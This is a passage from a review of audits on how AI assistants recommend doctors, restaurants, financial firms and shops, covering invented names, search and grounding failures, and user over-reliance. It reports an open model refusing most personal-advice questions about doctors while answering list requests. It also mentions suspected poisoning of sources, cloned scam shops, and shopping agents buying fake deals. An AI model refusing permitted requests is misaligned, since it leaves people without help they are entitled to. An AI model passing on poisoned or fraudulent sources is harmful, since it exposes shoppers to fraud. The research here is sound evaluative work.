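The 79.9% figure also allows a rough correction to the commercial model's match rate. Suppose that 97.9% of genuine matches are primary care doctors, as with search on, and that 13.5% of coincidental matches are. Then about 79% of the matches with search off were genuine, which lowers the share of recommended doctors who were real and in the right city from 10.8% to about 8.5%.

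Coincidence also makes it hard to interpret names that belong to doctors elsewhere. Of the open model's doctor names, 80% appeared somewhere in the national file, not far above the 69% for its shuffled names. Of the commercial model's unmatched names that were sampled, 54% belonged to no doctor anywhere in the file with search off, and 56% with search on. Combined with the match rates, these figures imply that about 48% of all recommended doctors were missing from the whole file with search off, and about 20% with search on. The 20% is not a rate of invention either, since it presumably includes doctors who don't bill Medicare or who go by another name.

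The low match rate for doctors also depends on how Ibrahim and Zaki worded their prompt. Without further instructions, models often named a clinic or a health system, which the researchers could not look up in a file of clinicians, so they added a sentence asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice. In a trial with the open model, this raised the share of replies that named an individual from 45% to 63%. A patient who doesn't ask for individuals will more often get the name of a clinic, and the researchers did not measure how many of those clinics exist.

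Wording also affected whether the open model answered. It never refused the request to "List a few well-regarded options", but it refused 64% to 84% of the questions about doctors and nursing homes that asked for personal advice, such as whom it would pick for a family member. The model had the same information about Denver's doctors in both cases, so its refusals were evidently a reaction to the kind of question, and they did not protect people who asked for a list.

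### Large and small cities

According to the theory of rarely mentioned facts, models should invent more names in places with less written about them. With search off, the commercial model's match rate was indeed higher in the largest third of metropolitan areas than in the smallest third, at 53.4% against 36.6% for advisory firms, 52.5% against 42.6% for hospitals, and 16.3% against 9.5% for doctors. With search on, the rates for doctors, nursing homes and advisory firms hardly differed by size, but the rate for hospitals was still higher in the largest areas (56.6%) than in the smallest (48.9%).

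The evidence for doctors is weaker than it appears from these numbers. When Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis to account for asking several questions about the same city, only the gap for advisory firms remained clear for the commercial model. The gap for doctors could be anywhere from −1 to 14 percentage points. An overall rate of 10.8% also implies that the middle third of cities had a worse rate than the smallest third, unless the largest cities contributed unusually few names.

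The open model's match rate for doctors also fell, from 7.7% in the largest cities to 3.1% in the smallest. Its matches were coincidences, so the rate was higher in big cities because they have more doctors whose names an invented one might match, not because the model knew more of the doctors there.

The smallest metropolitan area in the audit has about 600,000 residents, so the results don't show how assistants respond when somebody asks for a doctor in a town of 5,000.

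### Misconduct records among financial advisers

A real provider can still be a bad recommendation. Investment advisers must report criminal, regulatory and civil cases against them to the SEC, and 5.1% of the firms on its roster have reported at least one. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for such reports among the recommended firms they had matched to the roster.

| Firms with a reported case | Open model | Commercial model, search off | Commercial model, search on | SEC roster |
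|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 39.4% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Firms with more than 100 employees | 64.0% | 31.5% | 8.8% | 22.6% |

Without search, 18.3% of the commercial model's recommendations were firms with a record, 3.6 times their 5.1% share of the roster. Firm size explains much of this difference, because large firms have more cases to report and models answering from memory favor large firms. Among firms with more than 100 employees, the ratio was only 1.4. The model also kept recommending a few large firms that had records. Counting each firm once lowered the share with a record to 9.0%, which is still above the roster's 5.1%.

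Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that fame explains the rest. Penalties make news, and a model may remember a firm partly because of that coverage. They could not test this without access to the training text. With search on, the model recommended smaller local firms, and firms with more than 100 employees fell from 55% of its matches to 13%. The large firms it still recommended also had cleaner records. The audit counted everything on the SEC's form alike, from criminal convictions to regulatory penalties, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that clients were much safer.

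Search also improved the choice of nursing homes. The average home in these areas had 2.88 stars on Medicare's five-star scale. The homes that the commercial model recommended averaged 3.40 stars with search off and 4.44 with search on. When it searched, 88% of its replies about nursing homes cited a government source, usually Medicare's comparison site, compared with 1% of its replies about doctors. The replies about doctors relied mostly on hospital marketing and appointment-booking pages.

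The 3.40 stars also suggest that at least some of the nursing homes named from memory were genuine recommendations, because names that matched real homes by accident should have been about average in quality. Many of the unmatched names followed a template, such as the city's name plus "Nursing & Rehabilitation Center", which can easily produce a real name by accident.

### Restaurants in 304 neighborhoods

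Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. In each request, they gave the neighborhood's name and coordinates, a radius of 5 km and a short description of the customer, and asked for ten names and no other text. They created 320 customers by combining eight age groups, five income levels, two sexes and four descriptions ranging from local resident to tourist. They tested each model with every customer in every neighborhood, in two versions of the experiment, for a total of nearly a million requests.

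In the main version, the models answered from memory, and the researchers looked for each name in a list of restaurants within 5 km of the neighborhood's center. On average, 31.1% of the names had no match. The rate was lower for newer models, falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average implies a rate of about 41% for the remaining model, Llama 3.3 70B.

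Unmatched names were more common in neighborhoods whose restaurants had fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. This could be because models invent more names where their training data contains little about the real restaurants, but there are two other possible explanations. Restaurants with little presence online are probably also more likely to be missing from the researchers' list. Busy districts also have more restaurants within 5 km, so it is easier for a model to name ten real ones, and an invented name is more likely to match one on the list. The analysis of unmatched names did not adjust for the number of restaurants nearby.

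Web search made little difference. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna with search on, and the share of unmatched names fell by a statistically significant amount in only two of the five cities. The same neighborhoods tended to have high shares of unmatched names with and without search.

In the other version of the experiment, the model had to choose ten restaurants from a list in the prompt of 100 real ones, drawn at random from those within 5 km. The models almost never invented a restaurant, with an average rate of 0.0%. On average, however, 41.5% of the listed restaurants did not appear in any of a model's 320 replies for a neighborhood. If the model had spread its choices evenly, each restaurant would have appeared 32 times.

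The five models also tended to omit the same restaurants. Of all the restaurants, 18.8% were never chosen by any model, compared with the 2.0% expected if the models' omissions were independent. These omissions can't be explained by the models not knowing that the restaurants existed.

Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if 10% of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations. Independent restaurants would gain an average of about $14,300 a year each, while each McDonald's would lose about $42,400.

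### Why the two restaurant results differ

Ibrahim and Zaki also asked about restaurants, in 13 metropolitan areas, and looked up the recommended restaurants on Google Maps. They found 96% of those the commercial model recommended with search off and 99.5% of those it recommended with search on. The table compares their method with that of Chen and colleagues.

| | Ibrahim and Zaki | Chen and colleagues |
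|---|---|---|
| Area | 13 metropolitan areas | 304 neighborhoods, within 5 km of the center |
| Request | A few restaurants or the best three | Exactly ten, for each of 320 customers |
| List of real restaurants | Google Maps in 2026 | SafeGraph and Foursquare data from 2024 |
| Commercial models | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and two versions of Gemini Flash |
| Unit | Each different name, counted once | Each different name, counted once |
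| Unmatched from memory | 4% | 23.5% to 35.2% |

The two tests differ most in what they requested. The commercial model in Ibrahim and Zaki's test needed only about 200 different restaurants for 13 large areas, about 15 for each. That allowed it to rely on famous restaurants, and the ones it named had a median of 3.6 times as many Google reviews as a typical local restaurant. In the neighborhood test, a model had to produce ten names even if it could correctly name only three places nearby, and the instruction to return only names left no way to indicate a shortfall.

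Both teams counted each different name once, but this has a bigger effect when there are 320 customers. If a model gives each customer ten names, it makes 3,200 recommendations. If 70 real restaurants account for 3,100 of these and 30 invented ones account for the other 100, then 30% of the different names are invented, but only 3% of the recommendations are. The 24% for the newest models is therefore a share of different names, and the chance that any single recommendation is false could be much lower.

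The neighborhood test was also stricter about what counts as real. A restaurant 6 km from the center had no match, although it might still suit a customer with a car. A restaurant that opened after 2024 had no match either, unless its name closely resembled an older one. To check the effect of newer restaurants, Chen and colleagues added Yelp listings from 2026, and the new rates for individual neighborhoods had a correlation of 0.986 with the original ones. The same neighborhoods therefore did badly with either list, but the average may have changed, because a correlation can be that high even if every rate falls.

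The choice of model alone can make a large difference. When Ibrahim and Zaki tested the open model on restaurants, they found only 70% of its names on Google Maps, compared with 96% for the commercial model. That gap is wider than the one between the 4% and the 24%. Nobody has run one model through both tests, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

Search had only a weak effect in the neighborhood test, which may mean that many of the unmatched names were real restaurants that were too new or too far away to be matched. If most had been invented, looking up real restaurants should have removed many of them, as it did with doctors. The model may also have found too few restaurants for some neighborhoods and filled the rest of the list with invented names.

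### A closer look at unmatched names in Bali

In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) checked AI recommendations against a list of 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars compiled from Google, and individually investigated the names that did not match. The audit covered Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali popular with tourists. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with search on, answered 96 questions repeatedly over a week. Their 2,208 replies mentioned venues 12,439 times.

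At first, 19.7% of the mentions matched no venue on the list. Many of these were nicknames, new names or different spellings of listed venues, and correcting for them lowered the figure to 12.1%. Pitenin judged that only one name was probably invented, and it appeared ten times, or in 0.08% of all mentions.

The 0.08% rate of invention is a minimum, because Pitenin could neither confirm nor rule out the names in almost 11% of the mentions. Many of those names appeared only once. Some are probably tiny food stalls with no website, and others may be inventions. The evidence supports a rate between 0.08% and about 11%, and this range applies only to assistants that search.

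The assistants also recommended 14 real venues that had permanently closed, mentioning them 93 times in total. Audits can easily miss this error because a closed restaurant may stay on Google Maps and in older lists for years.

Norly, which sells AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, funded and conducted the study. It has a commercial interest in persuading owners that assistants overlook them. However, Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data, and the low figure for invented businesses does not obviously help Norly's sales.

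The three audits suggest that a strong commercial model asked for a few restaurants in a large city will nearly always name real ones, even from memory. The rate of about a quarter comes from a harder task, and some of the names counted in it are probably real.

### Which real businesses get recommended

In all three audits, assistants favored businesses with many reviews over those with high ratings. The recommended restaurants that Ibrahim and Zaki found had several times as many reviews as the typical restaurant, but their average rating was at most 0.11 stars higher. When Chen and colleagues gave models 100 real restaurants to choose from, the number of Yelp reviews was a much better predictor of the models' picks than the Yelp rating.

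In Bali, the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues on the list. Among those with at least 50 Google ratings, they left out 72.6%. Venues with more reviews, a website and published prices were more likely to appear. Higher-rated venues were not detectably more likely to appear, but they were more likely to be named first. These are correlations, so they don't show that building a website would help. A well-run café may have both a website and other qualities that attract recommendations.

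This preference probably keeps down the rate of invented restaurants, because places with thousands of reviews are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data. Individual doctors rarely have that many reviews. Someone who asks for a hidden gem instead of the best restaurant in town may be asking for the kind of place that training data covers least, but none of these audits tested that separately.

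### Repeated requests, locations and apps

Suburban and renamed providers still count as unmatched, but suburban locations account for few of the unmatched nursing homes or doctors. When Ibrahim and Zaki accepted nursing homes anywhere in the metropolitan area, the match rate rose from 32.7% to 39.2% with search off, and from 71.2% to 75.5% with search on. How strictly researchers compare names can affect the match rate much more, as the tests with product catalogs showed.

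Repeated requests also return different names. In the Bali audit, when the same assistant answered the same question twice, 22% to 45% of all the venues it named appeared in both replies, depending on the assistant. Pitenin found that replies collected two weeks apart differed no more than replies from the same week. The variation seems to come from randomness in how the assistants generate each answer, so asking each question once can give a fair average over many cities but little information about any one of them.

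Answers to shopping questions vary in a similar way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real questions about products to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini and to Google Search, three times each. On average, two replies to the same question shared 42% of their products in Google's AI Overviews, 29% on Gemini and less than 29% on ChatGPT. ChatGPT nevertheless presented its choice as a personal opinion, with phrases like "my pick", in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The researchers did not check whether the products existed, so the audit does not measure how often they were invented.

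Recommendations also vary with location. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, collected 31,200 answers to 300 questions that named no place, such as "best plumber near me". For "near me" questions like this, ChatGPT's answers to two identical requests shared 23% of the recommended names. When the software reported a different city with each request, the answers shared only 4%, as expected if the assistant is recommending local businesses.

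ChatGPT used the city that the software reported and ignored the location of the internet connection. Gemini ignored the reported city and used the location of the connection, but recognized only the country. An auditor in Toronto who sets the location to Denver will therefore get answers for Denver from ChatGPT and for Canada from Gemini. The three audits of restaurants and providers mostly avoided this problem by naming the place in the question.

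All three audits used developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps. On Gemini, as on ChatGPT, the developer interface and the app display largely different sources for the same question, with an average of 14.8% of their web domains in common, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Different sources don't necessarily mean a different number of false names, but nobody has repeated one of the large 2026 audits in the apps.

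Whether the app searches the web matters most. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT searched for every near-me question when it had a location. When it didn't, it responded to 63% of them by asking for a ZIP code or city. The test used a small model through the developer interface, but it suggests that ChatGPT's users now experience something closer to the 64% match rate for doctors than to the 11% rate without search. The figures without search still apply to people who turn search off or use apps whose model has no connection to the web.

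## Why search and grounding do not remove every fabrication

In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, search raised the match rate for doctors from 11% to 64%, which still left more than a third of the names unmatched. To recommend a real doctor, an assistant has to run a search, find pages about the right town, detect when those pages contain no answer, copy the details correctly, and avoid repeating a page that is itself false. Researchers have measured failures at each of these steps, but they used different systems and questions, so their figures can't be combined into one error rate.

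### Finding businesses in the wrong city

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four commercial models to recommend real estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in Warsaw, Dublin, Amsterdam, Vilnius and Tallinn, and requested a web search every time. Each model answered 120 questions five times, for a total of 2,400 replies.

The search did not always run. The first 600 replies from OpenAI's model came from memory, because the developer interface did not support search for that model and gave no warning. Żatuchin noticed this and collected the replies again, but a company building a recommendation service could easily miss the same problem. In the corrected data, 177 replies still cited no source. Of these, 136 contained only a question for the user, such as which Dublin they meant. The other 41, or 1.7% of all replies, may have been answers from memory.

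When the search did run, it sometimes returned results for the wrong city. Of the 2,400 replies, 182 (7.6%) cited at least one local business in the United States, usually in a town that shares the European city's name. For example, a question about car dealers in Warsaw could bring up the Toyota, Nissan and Chevrolet dealers in Warsaw, Indiana. The table shows how many of each city's citations led to American pages.

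| City in the question | Citations to American local businesses | Citations to any American page |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Dublin | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Amsterdam | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Vilnius | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tallinn | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Shared place names very probably cause most of these errors, since Vilnius and Tallinn have no American namesake. Shared business names cause a few more. For example, Tallinn and Minot, North Dakota, each have a dealer called Ideal Auto.

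The 7.6% is based on citations rather than recommendations, so it doesn't measure how many users would have received an American name. Żatuchin also counted 654 replies that seemed to name an individual professional. Removing people and businesses in the American towns left 35 of these replies (5%) naming no one. For Dublin, the figure was 23 of 119 (19%).

An American dealer in a list for Poland is a misplaced entity. The link beside the name makes the mistake harder to spot because it opens the website of a real dealer, in an American town called Warsaw. Adding the country to the question would presumably prevent most of these errors. Many American towns also share names with one another, but the study did not cover them. Żatuchin has a stake in a company that sells measurements of AI visibility, which is more relevant to the study's findings about who gets named than to its count of wrong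 cities.

### Answering when the documents contain no answer

A search for a dentist in a small town may return pages that mention no dentist there. The assistant should then report that it found nothing. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, used a benchmark called RIKER to test whether models do this.

Roig's software first filled a database with fictional people, companies and facts, then generated leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so Roig knew exactly what the documents left out. In the main test of invention, ten models each received several hundred documents at once, about as much text as a novel, and answered sets of 300 questions. Half the questions in each set were about something absent from the documents, so any specific answer to them was invented. Some were about a person or company that appeared nowhere in the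 documents, and others were about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

GLM-4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers to questions about absent things, at 2.1%, and Granite-4-Small had the highest, at 54.5%. GLM-4.5 also had the highest accuracy on questions that did have an answer, at 96.7%, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything.

Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting invention are distinct abilities. In one comparison that supports this, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 95.1% of the answerable questions right, nearly as many as GLM-4.5, but invented answers eight times as often. Across all ten models, however, those that answered more questions correctly tended to invent less, with a correlation of about −0.93. A buyer would still need to test for invention separately.

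Giving a model more text can make it fabricate more. In a related test, GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10% of questions about things absent from the documents when it had about 32,000 tokens of text, 23% with 128,000 and 79% with 200,000. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, did worst with the shortest documents. The shortest version of the test had only 11 such questions, so its figures are rough.

Roig works for Kamiwaza, an enterprise AI company. All of the models were openly downloadable and from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't give a rate for today's ChatGPT or Gemini. They do show that a model can invent an answer even when given every relevant document, so better search alone would not solve the problem. Users may not notice the invention. After testing eight AI search tools in March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review warned that their authoritative tone can make it hard to tell wrong answers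 from right ones.

### Changing a detail that the record gives correctly

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when its search returns the right record. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on 800 travel problems in two forms. In one form, the model received the question and the data in a single request. In the other, it acted as a travel assistant for Cambridge, England, and received the same data as search results during a conversation.

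In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pick out the restaurants that stayed open throughout a given period. It listed a restaurant called La Mimosa as closed on Thursdays, although the record in its input showed that the restaurant was open then. La Mimosa was in the database, but the model invented its closing day. A diner who relied on the answer would have gone elsewhere.

Another task was to say how often trains ran. In one case they ran every 60 minutes, but Qwen3 30B answered every 30 minutes and then listed departures to match, so every second train on its list was invented. Kartáč and colleagues noticed that models in conversation often state an answer first and justify it afterward, and suggest that they may invent details to fit what they have already written.

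Most of the models scored between 87% and 97% when they received a problem in one request, and much lower in conversation. The lower scores also reflect bad arithmetic and refusals to try, so they don't measure how often a model changes a record. The gap arose mainly because the conversation had several turns. Telling models to take more time over hard questions helped some of them, but a large gap remained. Models that work through a problem before replying might close it, but Kartáč and colleagues consider them too slow and expensive for live conversation.

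The legal research tools in the Stanford tests made a related error when they linked to a real decision that did not support the claim. In both cases, the genuine record makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

### Repeating a page that is false

An assistant can also copy a page accurately and be wrong because the page is wrong. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a test in which seven models answered 178 questions about real brands' phone numbers. Seer, a marketing agency, reports that 64% of the numbers matched the brand's customer service page. Of the cited sources, 59% were third-party sites, whose numbers may be out of date or come from scammers. The error rate is only approximate, because the overall figure of 64% is hard to reconcile with the 68% Seer gives for the least accurate assistant, and because a brand may have other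 numbers that work.

Fake shops are a more serious case. In November 2026 the company Podqi published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and what regional websites the brands had. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The risky shops included sites impersonating real retailers, sites using the names of defunct ones, and sellers of knockoffs. An impersonating site is a planted entity, but a knockoff seller may be a real business with bad products.

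Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports a total of 6,795 answers, exactly 15 for each brand from each assistant. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. If the three assistants answered equally often, risky shops appeared in 9% of all answers and were recommended in about 5%.

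Podqi sells software that finds counterfeits and fake websites, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*, so it has a commercial interest in its own figures on how often such sites appear. The comparison between the three assistants is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as Podqi judged all three by the same standard.

Smaller brands fared worst in the test. This fits the pattern for family doctors and little-known toys, because a small brand has few genuine pages that could appear instead of a fake one. A large brand can face the same problem if it loses its website. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next, so it no longer has its own official site. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then gave shoppers links to clones of the shop, which took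 orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. ChatGPT should have said that the official site no longer exists, the kind of answer many models in Roig's test failed to give.

Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found the clones, also found ChatGPT linking to fake versions of the website of Dunelm, a retailer whose official site is still running. The fraud can therefore work even when the real retailer has a website. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the material that ChatGPT's model relies on. That is possible, but an ordinary web search that returned the clones would also explain the links.

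McCarty Carino (2026) reports that the security firm Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. An assistant that can pay can do more damage, because the shopper has no chance to notice a suspicious web address before the purchase. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, though Claude Opus never did.

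Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes a harmless demonstration of the same weakness. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a false claim that he was a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT repeated it to other users. According to Gizmodo, Google's AI later answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT also seemed to have dropped the claim. By then the story had made international news, which a false claim about a small-town plumber is unlikely to do.

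Marketing companies have run similar tests with made-up businesses, and their results vary widely. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in a test by the agency Fractl, models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, but this was only the worst result. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, ChatGPT gave acceptable answers to 53 or 54 of 56 questions about the invented brand Xarumei. Perplexity failed about 40% of them and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi.

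In Ahrefs' test, an answer could pass if it was grounded in the fake brand's own website, so an assistant could score well by accurately describing a company that did not exist. All such tests have this difficulty. Gemini often refused to treat Xarumei as real because it could not find the brand in its search results or training data, which is more useful to a shopper.

### Limiting the answer to a list

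A developer can prevent most fabrications by making the model choose from a database instead of writing a name freely. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They asked three commercial models to find the medical terms in hospital discharge notes and give each its code from SNOMED CT, a large standard catalog of medical concepts. The researchers could identify every invented code by checking whether it was in the catalog.

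In one version, the models wrote the codes from memory. In the other, a search engine found the five catalog entries closest to each term, and the model picked one. The table gives three results for each version. Precision is the share of the model's output that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found.

| Model and method | Invented codes | Precision | Recall |
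|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from memory | 13.6% | 72% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, from five candidates | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 10.9% | 68% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from five candidates | 0.003% | 20% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from memory | 17.8% | 72% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, from five candidates | 0.003% | 20% | 25% |

When the models chose from five candidates, they almost stopped inventing codes, and each Claude model invented only one. Outdated codes, which are like restaurants that have closed, also fell from about 4% or 5% of distinct codes to less than 1%. But precision and recall dropped sharply, because a real code can still be wrong for the patient. The model also cannot choose the correct code if it is not among the candidates.

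It is unclear how much the method reduces accuracy. A third score, which measures how well the coded passages overlap with the correct ones, rose for all three models, from 5–9% to 12–15%. Born and colleagues also did not try to tune the search. An openly available dictionary-based system reached 77% precision and 78% recall on the same notes without inventing any codes, so a fixed list can produce good matches. The researchers' employer sells a competing system that scored higher still, but the company's software had helped produce the answer key. The researchers acknowledge this bias, which affects the accuracy scores but not the count of nonexistent codes.

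For restaurants, the model could pick an entry from a database and the software could print the name, address and opening hours directly from it. This would have prevented the mistake about La Mimosa, as long as the model could not rewrite the hours. In Chen and colleagues' audit, models given a fixed list of restaurants almost never invented one. However, the list has to be fairly complete, and somebody has to pay to keep it up to date. The method also adds steps. In the medical study, the model had to run twice, with a database search in between.

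Google lets developers connect its Gemini models to Google Maps. This should make invented restaurants rare, since each name would come with a map entry. It would help less with an individual doctor who has no entry, or with a closed café that is still on the map. Although Google runs Maps, its AI Overviews described an open bookshop in Ohio as permanently closed.

### Checking each name before the user sees it

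Developers can instead let the model write freely and check the result. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that extracts each name, number and noun phrase from an answer and looks for the passage in the retrieved pages that best supports it. The checker compares wording, meaning and any numbers, and looks for contradictions. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the strongest passage, because a match that depends on one accidental overlap of words is likely to disappear. The researchers trained a model on the resulting scores to mark unsupported names.

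The trained checkers judged about 80% to 84% of answers correctly, depending on the model, compared with 78% to 80% for the best of the 11 rival methods. The tests used three small, older models and material such as Wikipedia and car manuals, so a newer system might do better.

A checker with 80% accuracy would remove many real businesses if the software deleted every name that failed. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 names, of which 50 are invented, and the checker is right about 80% of the names in each group. It would remove 40 of the invented names, but also 190 of the 950 real ones. The share of invented names would fall from 5% to 1.3%. Sending the doubtful names to a second check would save many of the real ones, but the answer would be slower and more expensive.

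The checker also relies entirely on the pages the search found. Jia and colleagues warn that it may fail if those pages are incomplete. It would approve a fake shop too, because the shop's website supports the name.

A check against an independent registry avoids that weakness, but the registry must be reasonably complete. Żatuchin compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn and compared it with the individuals the models had named. The list contained only 6.8% of them, and none of those named in Poland. An assistant that used the list as a filter would have discarded nearly everyone. An official register of licensed brokers is much more complete than a LinkedIn sample, but not every trade or country has such a register.

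Even with a good list, the software has to recognize the names. Żatuchin's matching program could not detect a name that began with an accented capital, so it missed a Baltic car salesperson whom the models had named in 19 replies. It also failed on all 67 Dutch names in the list that contained a lowercase word, like the "van" in "van Dijk".

Checking a business's location is also hard. Żatuchin first tried to identify American businesses from their web addresses, which flagged 27 websites, four of them wrongly. A closer look at the unflagged sites found 55 more American ones, which together had more citations than the 27 flagged sites. Yelp, LinkedIn and Indeed serve both continents, so the software has to read the business's address on the page itself.

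SNOMED CT medical codes are easier to check than names because the last digit of each code is calculated from the others, while a restaurant's name has no such check digit. In most versions of the medical test, the check digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes, so a program could reject them almost instantly.

### Asking a question or declining to answer

When it is unclear which city the user means, an assistant can ask. Of the four models in Żatuchin's test, only GPT-5.6 Sol did this regularly. It asked for clarification in 63% of its replies about Dublin, 29% about Warsaw and 21% about Amsterdam, and never about Vilnius or Tallinn, which had no namesake to confuse them with. The question takes the user a few seconds to answer, and someone who lives in Ireland may find it silly. An app that already has the user's location does not need to ask.

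Declining to answer also takes little computation. GLM-4.5 declined nearly every unanswerable question and still got most of the others right. Declining when unsure excludes more real businesses when there is little evidence that they exist. Gemini was right not to accept Xarumei as real, but it would find similarly little evidence of a real shop that opened last week, and the same caution would keep new customers away from that shop.

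A model can also give a less specific answer. In Żatuchin's test, Grok 4.5 named an individual professional in 38% of its replies, compared with 9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Naming only the company may be safer, because a company usually has more of a record on the web than any one of its agents, but the user then has to find the right person there. Żatuchin did not check whether the named people existed, so the study doesn't show whether naming fewer individuals prevented any errors.

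### Showing what kind of source supports a name

Assistants already show links, but users can't tell from a link alone whether an independent source has confirmed that the business exists. About 45% of the citations in Żatuchin's data led to companies' own websites. A short label could distinguish these from a state license register or a newspaper, so that a cautious shopper could see when a store's only source is its own website. Unlike deleting doubtful names, labels would not remove any real business from the answer.

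Software can easily get the labels wrong. Żatuchin's first program labelled 87% of all citations as employer-owned pages, including those to Reddit, the most cited site, because that was its default category. To correct this, Żatuchin had the 800 most-cited sites classified one by one with AI help, but 478 less common sites still have no category. Cloned shops would be especially hard to label, since their makers copy the real store's design and choose a similar web address. If the software labelled a clone as the brand's official website, shoppers would have one more reason to trust the fake shop.

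## Studies of reliance on AI answers and of who bears the loss

Links and source labels protect only the people who use them. Researchers have planted errors in AI answers to see who notices them, and recorded how often people open the sources.

### Choosing a car with a faulty tool

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose the better SUV from each of five pairs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered without looking anything up. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long.

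The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a roomy car look small. Only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. Thirty people asked the tool a single question about this pair. All 23 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car, while the other seven got a right answer and chose correctly. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked for it again, and the AI and search groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

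The researchers picked a car they knew the tool got wrong, so the 47% figure does not measure how often AI misleads shoppers in general. The AI group also had no search engine during the task, unlike most shoppers.

### Checking when the web is a click away

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for half of the questions. Participants could check the answer by clicking a button below it that opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

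Eighty-two people opened pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. Only 54 did so on some of the questions, although 115 said afterward that they checked under certain conditions. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. Participants were no more likely to open an outside page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Opening more of these pages did not predict a correct answer either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for agreement with the chatbot's answer, because they had seen it first. People who tended to consult a second AI source answered more accurately, but they may have differed from other participants in ways that explain this. A second assistant might also be less useful for a question about a local plumber than for one about plants, since both assistants may have equally little information about the plumber.

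About half the participants used a chatbot with a warm manner and emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants, though this estimate is imprecise.

Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants in this study opened, even though every answer had a search button under it and software recorded their visits. People probably check less in everyday life. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) explicitly asked participants to judge whether answers from nine AI systems were accurate. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

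Shoppers can also fail to notice that an assistant is promoting sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalog of Kindle titles. When an AI assistant actively promoted sponsored books, 17.9% of participants noticed the persuasion. When it also concealed its intent, 9.5% did. All the titles were real, so the experiment did not test whether people notice invented ones.

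### Warnings, highlighting and citations

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues colored the measurements in the tool's answers by the probability the model had assigned them. Red marked a probability of 50% or less. In a hard choice between two cars, 26% of participants chose correctly without coloring, 53% with red alone, and 58% with red plus green for the remaining measurements. The coloring helped mainly by prompting people to ask a second question.

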